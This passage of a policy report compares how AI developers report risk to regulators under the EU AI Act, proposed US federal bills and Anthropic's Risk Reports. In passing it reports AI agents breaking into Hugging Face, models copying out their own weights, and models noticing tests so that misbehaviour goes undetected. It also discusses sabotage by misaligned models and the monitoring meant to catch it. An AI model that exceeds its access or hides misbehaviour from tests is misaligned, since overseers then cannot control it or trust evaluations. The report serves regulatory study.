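| Before releasing a deliberate change that undermines that case | Completes the update |
| At least every six months | Updates the report on its most capable models on the market |
| At least every 12 months after a model goes on the market | Reviews the safety framework |

The AI Office gets the reports without redactions, except where national security law requires redactions. It may let a developer acting in good faith file up to 15 business days late, but the developer must immediately send an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risk.

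New tools, more computing power for each answer, or a new use for the model can trigger an update to the model report. A near miss involving a similar model, or a better test that casts doubt on the old one, can also trigger one. The six-monthly update isn't necessary if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is as safe as an approved reference model.

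Internal use is the main gap in this schedule. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. A developer that uses a new model internally for weeks before announcing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, wouldn't owe the AI Office a report on it during those weeks, although its reports on older models should give the office some warning. The summaries that California requires are much less detailed, but they cover internal use.

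In the yearly review of its safety framework, the developer checks whether its rules still suit its models and records each time it broke them and why. It has to do this sooner if it has grounds to think the framework is failing. The rule on notifying the AI Office refers only to the framework and its updates, not the review, so the office may have to ask for the developer's list of its own violations, which would be very useful to a regulator.

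Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Samwald and colleagues give developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a person or the model itself copies out the model's weights. This rule applies even if no one is killed or injured, unlike California's rule on stolen weights. European reports must also eventually include a root cause analysis, which the American states don't require.

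### What stays confidential

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover everything the Commission obtains under Article 55, including trade secrets. Developers would probably be much less willing to hand over unredacted reports without that protection.

Samwald and colleagues ask developers to publish shortened versions of the framework and the Model Reports, with a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Developers may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard.

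Under the Code, developers have to publish a summary of a model report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This provision doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. A developer could argue that no public summary is necessary because the AI Office can assess the risks from the full report. The provision also doesn't require a developer to describe what it removed, whereas Illinois requires this for audit reports.

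### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, developers had duties under Article 55 but the Commission couldn't enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office. The office's weakness was clear that spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to its own cyber model.

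The grace period ended on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The American states' maximum fines are much smaller.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be wrong, because the press was reporting on the requests by 26 August.

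The requests' legal force is somewhat unclear. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but they were titled "Simple request for information", and the Act's separate rules for AI systems let companies decline to answer a simple request. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says companies must answer requests about models. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

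Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. She didn't name the recipients but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission left out others because it was already in close contact with them.

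*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Many probably got only questions about copyright and training data, since Euractiv connects the figure of 30 with those questions, and Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

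A complete Model Report should already cover several of the safety questions, because it has to describe the developer's security and the access it gives to evaluators. The Commission may have been asking companies that hadn't signed the Code, or signatories whose older models still had extra time to comply. It may also have found the existing reports not detailed enough. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the Commission has published neither the requests nor the reports. In October it was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48, and the requests didn't mean that any company had broken the law.

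The Commission also wants to rely less on what companies write. It is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Hiring enough staff may be harder. The AI Office has 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 in the safety unit.

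The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 55. It postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in some medical devices, and required that the AI Office get adequate resources. It also gave the office powers over AI systems built on a model from the same company, such as a developer's own chatbot. The office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, and it must publish its decisions on violations, including the company's name.

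### The missing public report

Neither Article 55 nor the 2026 amendments require the Commission to publish a regular account of the risks that developers report. The Code couldn't create such a duty, because it contains only commitments by companies. The Commission does help produce a yearly public report on the risks of large platforms.

The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains, but the list doesn't describe the risks. The amended Article 56 also requires it to publish an assessment of whether the codes of practice are adequate. The Commission must regularly monitor whether signatories are achieving the Code's objectives, so it could use this assessment to explain what it has learned from their reports. But the article doesn't require such an explanation or set a yearly date for publication.

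The public does not get a comparison between companies, which no developer's own summary can provide. The AI Office could make one from its files. It could also publish the range of dates by which companies expect to reach their next risk tiers, which would help anyone planning hospital security or writing a law. This would also help legislators outside the EU, such as those in the United States, where officials have no right to see these reports.

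The experts who led the drafting of the Code wrote, in their statement accompanying the European Commission text, that the files would give the AI Office "unique information", which it should use to work much more actively with other governments. They didn't call for a public report, but they complained that nobody at the office was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and proposed a unit of technical experts to do it. A yearly report would give such a unit a deadline and require someone to read all the files together.

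Their statement also points to some of the objections. They asked the office to respect trade secrets and to keep security risks in mind when working with other governments, and both concerns would be greater for a public document. So few companies file that anonymity would again offer little protection. Developers might also write less frankly if they expected their admissions to be published, even anonymously. Writing the report would also take the office's scarce experts away from examining models.

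These are good reasons to keep the Model Reports confidential, but weaker reasons to withhold totals, such as how many models reached a new risk tier, how many had no outside evaluation before release, and how many serious incidents developers reported. The office could count these from filings it already receives, and the totals would reveal very little about how any company builds its models.

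## Proposals for a United States federal system

The United States came close to collecting developers' test results before the European Union did. In September 2024, ten months before the European Commission published its Code of Practice, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required reports from developers of the most powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters. They would have described their development work, their cybersecurity and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The bureau wanted to know whether models could assist in cyberattacks or help non-experts make weapons. It could have expected to receive the seven-in-ten result from the hypothetical cyber test.

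Companies would have had to report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or planned to do so within six months. Officials would therefore sometimes have learned about a model before its training began.

The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government survey industries that national defence depends on. The bureau had long surveyed defence suppliers this way, and it ran a pilot survey of AI companies earlier in 2024. President Biden had directed the department to collect this information in his executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department issued a final rule, and the rule never took effect.

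The proposal included only the first of the two steps, reporting by developers to the government. The bureau wanted the information for its own defence assessment, and its announcement doesn't mention a public report. The episode is also a good argument for putting reporting duties in a statute, since a new president can quickly cancel an executive order.

### Who would file under the FRONTIER Act

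The most developed proposed statute is H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft the two had released in June. That draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

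The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the filings. It divides developers into three tiers by size, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
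| Revenue over three years | No minimum | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main duties added | Transparency reports and incident reports | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

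The revenue test for large developers is much easier to meet than the states' test of $500 million in one year. A laboratory funded by investors could still be exempt if it sold almost nothing, but one with modest sales would have to file. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which would make it hard to cover a developer that learned to train a dangerous model cheaply.

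The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk oddly leaves out a model's help with cyberattacks. The FRONTIER Act adds help with a "cyber weapon", provided that the help isn't publicly available. The seven-in-ten result might therefore count under the bill, if the developer could foresee harm on the scale that it and the state laws require. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", and a company could argue that advice on breaking into a network isn't one.

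### What companies would report

A frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report would have to cover each catastrophic risk assessment made under the developer's safety framework, along with its results, whereas California requires only summaries. But the smallest developers wouldn't need a safety framework, so they may have no assessments to report.

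Developers could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as they explained the redactions publicly and sent the Under Secretary the full text. This is better than the Illinois rule, which gives officials no clear right to read the redacted parts of an audit. But the federal drafters copied much of the Illinois audit and seem to have copied this problem too. One provision gives the Under Secretary the redacted audit report, while the general rule on redactions entitles the Under Secretary to the unredacted version of anything a developer publishes. The general rule would probably prevail, but Congress could remove the contradiction with one line.

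Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a duty to report risk from models "including internal use", which sounds broader. The legislative text requires regular filings only on internal use, though developers can report on their other models through the same channel.

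This summary resembles California's, with three improvements. The Under Secretary must review every summary, which California's emergency office does not have to do. The Under Secretary can also set the format by regulation, and so could ask every company for the same figures. Finally, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the summaries and the incident reports.

The bill is weaker on false statements. It forbids companies from knowingly making inaccurate or misleading statements in transparency reports. It also penalises false information in a large developer's registration, and material misrepresentations or omissions in a very large developer's report to the Under Secretary on its verifier's findings. These provisions don't cover misleading quarterly summaries, although general federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a government agency about something important.

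#### Two kinds of outside check

A large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer could pass this audit even if its framework were too weak.

As a second, more extensive check, very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. This verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine internal use as well as released models. At least every six months, it would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften the findings before the government saw them. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that response was adequate.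 Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website.

If later evidence undermined the verifier's conclusion, the verifier would have to tell the government within a week. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

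These reports would be the most informative public documents in the system, but the standard behind them is strange. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Suppose a verifier valued a model's benefits at $500 billion and a human life at $10 million. The verifier could then accept a 1 per cent chance of an accident that killed a million people, because the expected loss would be only $100 billion. The bill doesn't require this calculation, and most verifiers would presumably reject the result, but it contains no other test. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same safeguards because they valued a future cancer drug differently.

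### What the government would report

Officials would have to produce seven kinds of report or notice under the FRONTIER Act.

| Subject | Author | Timing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents, anonymised and aggregated | Under Secretary | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | Congress and the President |
| The market for licensed verifiers and their independence | Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor | Yearly | Two congressional committees |
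| Use of the emergency power to restrict models | Secretary of Commerce | At least every six months | Four congressional committees |
| Each emergency order and how it ended | Secretary of Commerce | Within three days of the order and seven days of its end | The same four committees |
| Final emergency orders, renewals and rescissions | Secretary of Commerce | After each decision | The public |
| Large developers that have registered | Under Secretary | Continuously | The public |
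| Whether to raise the size thresholds | Under Secretary | At least every two years | The public |

None of these is a yearly public risk report. The yearly report on incidents comes closest. It is the only one of the seven that would describe what had gone wrong across the industry, so it is surprising that the summary from Rep. Trahan's office doesn't mention it. The summary names only the yearly report on verifiers and the half-yearly one on emergency orders.

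Even so, the report would be as narrow as California's. The bill wouldn't require the Under Secretary or Congress to publish it, though Congress often releases reports it receives.

The report would contain too little information, even though the Under Secretary's office would have plenty on file. If five companies qualified as very large, the Under Secretary would usually receive 20 quarterly summaries and at least ten verifiers' assessments from them each year. The Under Secretary would have to review all the summaries but wouldn't have to tell anyone outside the office what they had in common.

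Congress could fix this with a short amendment requiring the yearly report to cover the summaries and assessments as well as the incidents, and requiring the Under Secretary to post it online. The bill already lists what officials must leave out, including trade secrets and anything that would compromise national security. The amendment would add little paperwork for developers, who would already have filed all the necessary information.

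Without that amendment, outsiders could try to write the report themselves from the documents on companies' websites. They would have the redacted assessments of very large developers and the redacted audits of large ones, but not the quarterly summaries. The bill exempts verifiers' reports, but not the summaries, from the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist could request a summary. The government would probably refuse, since the general law already protects confidential business information.

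The published emergency orders might reveal more than any of the periodic reports, because they would name the developer and the model and give the Secretary's reasons, with some redactions, but they would be rare. The bill would make such orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases based on "unspecified criteria". If that is true, a published order with reasons would be a clear improvement.

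### Incident reports without much in them

A company could satisfy the bill's requirements for an incident report in a few lines giving the date, the reason the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use. The bill also requires "information relating to such incident", but doesn't specify that this must include the cause, who was affected, or what the company has changed since. California, by contrast, requires a short description of what happened.

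The proposed federal definition of an incident is much better than the states' because it includes the theft of a model's weights and a loss of control, even if nobody dies. The Under Secretary would therefore hear about more events, but might learn very little about each one.

The bill lets the Under Secretary require more information by regulation. The Under Secretary could use this power to create a proper form, with a root cause analysis like the one that European rules eventually require. But regulations take months and apply to everyone, so they wouldn't help an official who received a vague report and wanted to see the company's logs the next day.

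The bill doesn't give the Under Secretary a general power to investigate, such as by issuing a subpoena, searching an office or questioning an employee. For very large developers, though, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident and see the verifier's full report and supporting materials on request. A developer that spent $9 billion over three years would have no verifier, so the Under Secretary would have to rely on the yearly audit and whatever the company chose to write.

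The Attorney General could sue a company that broke the reporting rules and obtain documents in the lawsuit. Fines would run up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a filing 30 days late could cost the company $30 million. But the government usually needs some evidence to start a lawsuit, and an agency that can't demand records may never find it.

Employees could supply that evidence if they felt safe doing so. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the June draft contained strong whistleblower protections but the FRONTIER Act left them all out. The omission is odd because the bill creates a confidential channel through which anyone can report an incident. The post suggests that employees who use the channel could lose their jobs. State law would still protect some employees in California and Illinois, since the federal bill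 doesn't seem to displace it, but a researcher in New York would have much less protection.

### Filings about machines that do research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its own plan in August 2026. Its tests for coverage are simpler than the FRONTIER Act's. To be covered, a developer must have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and must have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. There is no revenue test, so a secretive laboratory that sells nothing would still have to file if it met both tests.

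ARI would have developers publish regular risk reports and would also require them to send the government confidential filings on the automation of AI research and development. Companies would file every quarter and within four business days of any material change in automation. The group borrowed this schedule from the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules for public companies.

For each of four categories of research work, the filings would give figures that an examiner could check, including the share of computing power used for work AI systems do autonomously and the share of that work a human reviews. A company might report that its models used 40 per cent of the computing in one category and that staff reviewed one output in 20. If the figures a year later were 80 per cent and one in 500, officials without expertise in machine learning could see that human oversight had decreased.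 Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many researchers' work the models were doing, but only as a supplement.

ARI gives three reasons for singling out this subject. Automated research could speed up progress on every other dangerous ability, perhaps faster than regulators can revise their standards. Human oversight weakens as automation grows, so a government that waits will find less to observe. Experts also disagree about whether AI systems that improve AI will produce runaway acceleration or stall, and companies hold the evidence and have reasons to keep it private.

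Under ARI's plan, the government would combine the filings into a yearly aggregate report, which it would be expected to publish. Companies would publish summaries only for the category on safety, evaluation and oversight, because the others are more commercially sensitive. The aggregate report would come much closer to a public risk report than anything in the FRONTIER Act, and its figures could be compared from year to year. But it would cover only one of the plan's five areas of risk, leaving out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control. For example, it could show how much research AI systems did last year, but not whether they had become better at helping novices attack a hospital.

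The reported figures would also depend heavily on definitions that ARI leaves to the regulator. If a model works for a week after a person types one instruction, a company could classify that week as either autonomous or supervised. Because only a handful of companies would file, one company's generous definition could substantially change the industry's total.

ARI addresses the problem of getting developers to report frankly more directly than the FRONTIER Act does. No developer would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, and developers that found and corrected their own mistakes in good faith would be protected. European platforms have no such assurance, and some may have written vague reports for that reason. But a company's disclosures could still lead to an examination or stricter reporting requirements.

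The two plans differ on who should check the companies. ARI wants government examiners to start the work, with a standing team at each developer modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers would join later, and only in areas where the regulator certified that enough competent ones existed. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers from the beginning and shields them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. ARI thinks nothing could be worse for safety than a thriving verification industry with immunity for negligence. ARI's approach seems safer but needs many more skilled officials. The European AI Office has 40 people working on AI safety, which shows how hard such officials may be to hire.

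### Testing by the government

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which relies less on companies' own accounts. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of the most powerful models would have to take part before release and hand over materials on request, potentially including code and model weights. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

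The department would use what it learned to write a plan for permanent federal oversight, send it to Congress and update it every year. The division of labour resembles that of the bank stress tests. The department could run the replica-network test on every developer's model with the same network and similar novices, which would make the results comparable. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor ARI's yearly aggregate would guarantee that.

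But much of this report to Congress might be kept from the public. Some of the tests would be classified, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a nuclear weapon would itself be dangerous. The bill would give legislators better evidence than the other proposals would, but the public would see only what legislators chose to release.

### What the developers have asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic both want federal rules, but their early proposals included little regular reporting to a regulator. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership between the government and AI companies that would have exempted participants from state rules on frontier models. It had evidently moved some way from that position by 2 June 2026, when it published a fuller federal plan for Congress. The plan came a day after a White House executive order on AI and two days before Obernolte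 and Trahan released their draft. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes it as a proposal for how the United States should govern its most capable AI systems.

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which it called a "secure development framework", and a system card with each new model. Officials would have read the same documents as the public. The law would also have protected whistleblowers and forbidden companies to lie about whether they were following their frameworks.

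That approach has an advantage, because public documents are harder to ignore than ones the government keeps confidential. It also suits Anthropic, which already publishes such documents and would have had to change little. But under this kind of law, a regulator would learn about a dangerous internal model only when the company decided to release it or write about it, and nobody would be responsible for comparing different companies' findings.

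### The fight over state law

Preemption, Congress's power to override state laws, has caused more argument than any question about the reports' contents. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office identifies the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The word "new" creates some doubt about whether the ban covers existing laws, but the ban applies to enforcing a law as well as adopting one.

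The main loss to the two-step system would be the yearly reports in New York and Illinois. Officials there can write about anything relevant to frontier model safety, while the federal Under Secretary would only be required to report on incidents. A state could still publish its own opinions about AI risk, but it couldn't make developers provide the evidence.

The text has other problems that a careful committee could fix. The ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, but developers would then have a year to publish a safety framework and arrange an audit, and the federal channel for incident reports might not open for six months. In the meantime, a company could be subject to neither the state duties nor the federal ones. The ban on state incident reporting is also wider than the federal duty that would replace it. It covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", so a state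 might be unable to require reports about smaller models that the federal law doesn't cover.

The June draft would have preempted a broader group of laws than the FRONTIER Act would, namely those that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Its preemption would have lasted only three years, while the FRONTIER Act's ban has no expiry date. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the June draft's supporters, and the consumer group Public Citizen and the labour federation AFL-CIO among those who objected to its preemption. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that campaigns for mandatory audits, welcomed the FRONTIER Act's narrower scope and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

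Supporters of preemption want one national standard. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the country fall behind China. Only three states had passed such laws by the summer of 2026, all on California's model, so the patchwork was still fairly small. The better argument is the practical one that a single federal form would make filings easier to compare, and that each extra agency holding a company's most sensitive findings gives thieves another place to steal them from.

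Opponents expect Congress to move too slowly. In a statement MeriTalk quoted, Brad Carson, ARI's president, described state lawmakers as "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. The history of the three laws supports him. California removed independent audits from its bill in 2025, and Illinois added them to its own within a year. If Congress had made California's law federal in 2025 and barred states from going further, Illinois couldn't have added the audits.

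ARI would keep one national standard but let states require more. A federal filing would satisfy a state's requirement if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. For example, if New York and the federal government required the same quarterly summary, a company would write it once, but it would also have to produce a public version if New York required one. Companies would certainly go to court over which rules are "at least as protective", but that seems acceptable if it lets states improve on a federal law that may be weak in places.

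### After the November election

The FRONTIER Act moved slowly through the autumn. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, had hoped to add language on keeping models contained and to get a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December.

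Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Trahan began to rewrite the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. It cites a Politico account in which the new version overrides only less strict state laws, expands incident reporting, and adds disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Those disclosures and audits would bring the bill closer to ARI's plan. Trahan circulated a summary on 19 November that promised a "federal floor", but she hadn't released the bill's text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

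She also faces competing plans from within her own party. Representative Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure with its own federal floor. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can decline, at least until Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas in January 2027.

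President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. A reporting law will therefore need some Republican support, which is why the loss of Obernolte would matter. On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on the core ideas for a law or on whether it should override state laws. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so even an unchanged version would have to be reintroduced and go through committee again.

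## The risk reports that AI companies already write

Congress hasn't decided what developers should file, but Anthropic has been publishing something close to a developer risk report since February 2026, as it promised in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It posts these reports online with some passages removed, whereas the Model Reports under the European Union's code go to the AI Office in confidence. Anthropic's reports are good evidence of what a fairly willing company tells the public and how much readers can check.

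### What Anthropic promises to report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report describes its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August 2026 covers the period to 15 July, the earliest cutoff allowed. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of that model.

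The policy names four threats that every report must cover:

- a model helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons
- a model replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind
- a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, sabotages something important, such as the training of its successors
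- models automate so much research that progress becomes fast enough to threaten international security

Cyberattacks by users aren't on the list, so the hypothetical seven-in-ten result has no obvious place in these reports. Anthropic does publish cyber results elsewhere. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with an earlier model on tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

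For each threat, the company must give its test results, describe its safeguards and how well they work, and assess the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from the previous report's description. California's summaries don't have to contain anything like these cases, which were the most revealing part of the August report.

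A Risk Report is a different document from a state filing. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, giving existential threats as an example. It addresses the definition in California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

### An argument in eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, and its section on misalignment reads a little like a proof. It deals mainly with two models, Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which The Next Web describes as an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release.

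Anthropic's case consists of eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed. The next three are that the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that misalignment that appears only in certain situations should also cause little harm. Two more are that safeguards such as monitoring, reviews of code changes and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, but are only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive and undetected. The last two are that Anthropic has considered enough threats and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

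Anthropic bases its claim that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker judgements. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" from experience with its earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" from experiments with deliberately harmful training. Its judgement is also "somewhat unlikely" from a review of how it trained these particular models, and "unlikely" from the alignment assessment, in which staff look for bad behaviour directly.

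Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are fairly independent and the tests are good at finding bad models. Suppose that before any testing, a model has a one-in-five chance of having hidden bad goals. If the tests never raise a false alarm, a clean result cuts that chance to about 6 per cent when they catch 75 per cent of such models, but only to about 16 per cent when they catch 25 per cent.

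METR (2026), an outside reviewer, assessed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but found problems with the reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment testing, which is the share of bad models that the tests would catch.

A model that recognises a test is harder to catch misbehaving. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic says its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, and admits that its methods for measuring this are imperfect. The company lists the problem among the limitations of its argument, but readers have no way to work out how much it matters.

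In its August report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was "low", up from "very low" in February. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributes this judgement to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### The filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons include classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors chatted with the company's models to provide feedback for training. A software setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the traffic reached none of the company's monitoring systems. The Russian technology site iXBT gives a detailed account in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с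 отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026).

The February report came out while the filters were still off. Anthropic hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so its description of the safeguards was unintentionally wrong. METR reviewed only the part of the report about automated research. Even a careful reviewer of the biological section would probably have missed the fault, because it was in the software and not in the text.

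In August, Anthropic told readers that it had found no clear malicious use during those eleven months. The evidence for this claim went through three stages:

| Stage | Number of conversations |
|---|---|
| Conversations on the affected platforms | 133 million |
| Flagged as suspicious by another model, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,197 |
| Read closely | 62 |

Of the flagged conversations, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.

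A search like this is sensible, since nobody could read 133 million conversations. But the conclusion depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, particularly any in which someone spread a request over several innocent-looking chats. Anthropic could estimate this by hiding a few hundred known dangerous conversations among the real ones and counting how many the model flagged. An outsider would also want to know how the company chose the 62. The public has to trust Anthropic on all of this because the conversations are private.

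iXBT describes a second failure, in which contractors obtained a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. That model ran without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery of the eleven-month gap made other unknown problems more likely.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this. But it discovered the gap in April, and readers of its Risk Reports didn't learn about it until August. A regulator receiving quarterly reports might have heard about it sooner.

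Anthropic had the model Mythos 5 check the draft of the report. Mythos 5 wrote that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that the company had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it, which was unusually open, but the public still doesn't know what the incident was.

### What "low" means

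The policy sets no scale for words such as "low" and "very low". Anthropic came closer to a definition in a 2025 pilot report, which called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), this meant that the models posed no "significant risk" of acting by themselves in ways that contribute "significantly" to a later catastrophe. This definition gives no probability and relies on the word "significant", which is also vague.

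Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the headline ratings are words. A move from "very low" to "low" shows that the risk rose but not by how much. The chance of a catastrophe could have risen from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, or from one in 200 to one in 50, and governments would respond very differently to those two cases.

The ratings also mix up how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Some of the eight claims are about likelihood, and others are about "expected harm", which is the probability multiplied by the damage. An accident that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would kill a million people is unlikely, but its expected harm is a thousand deaths.

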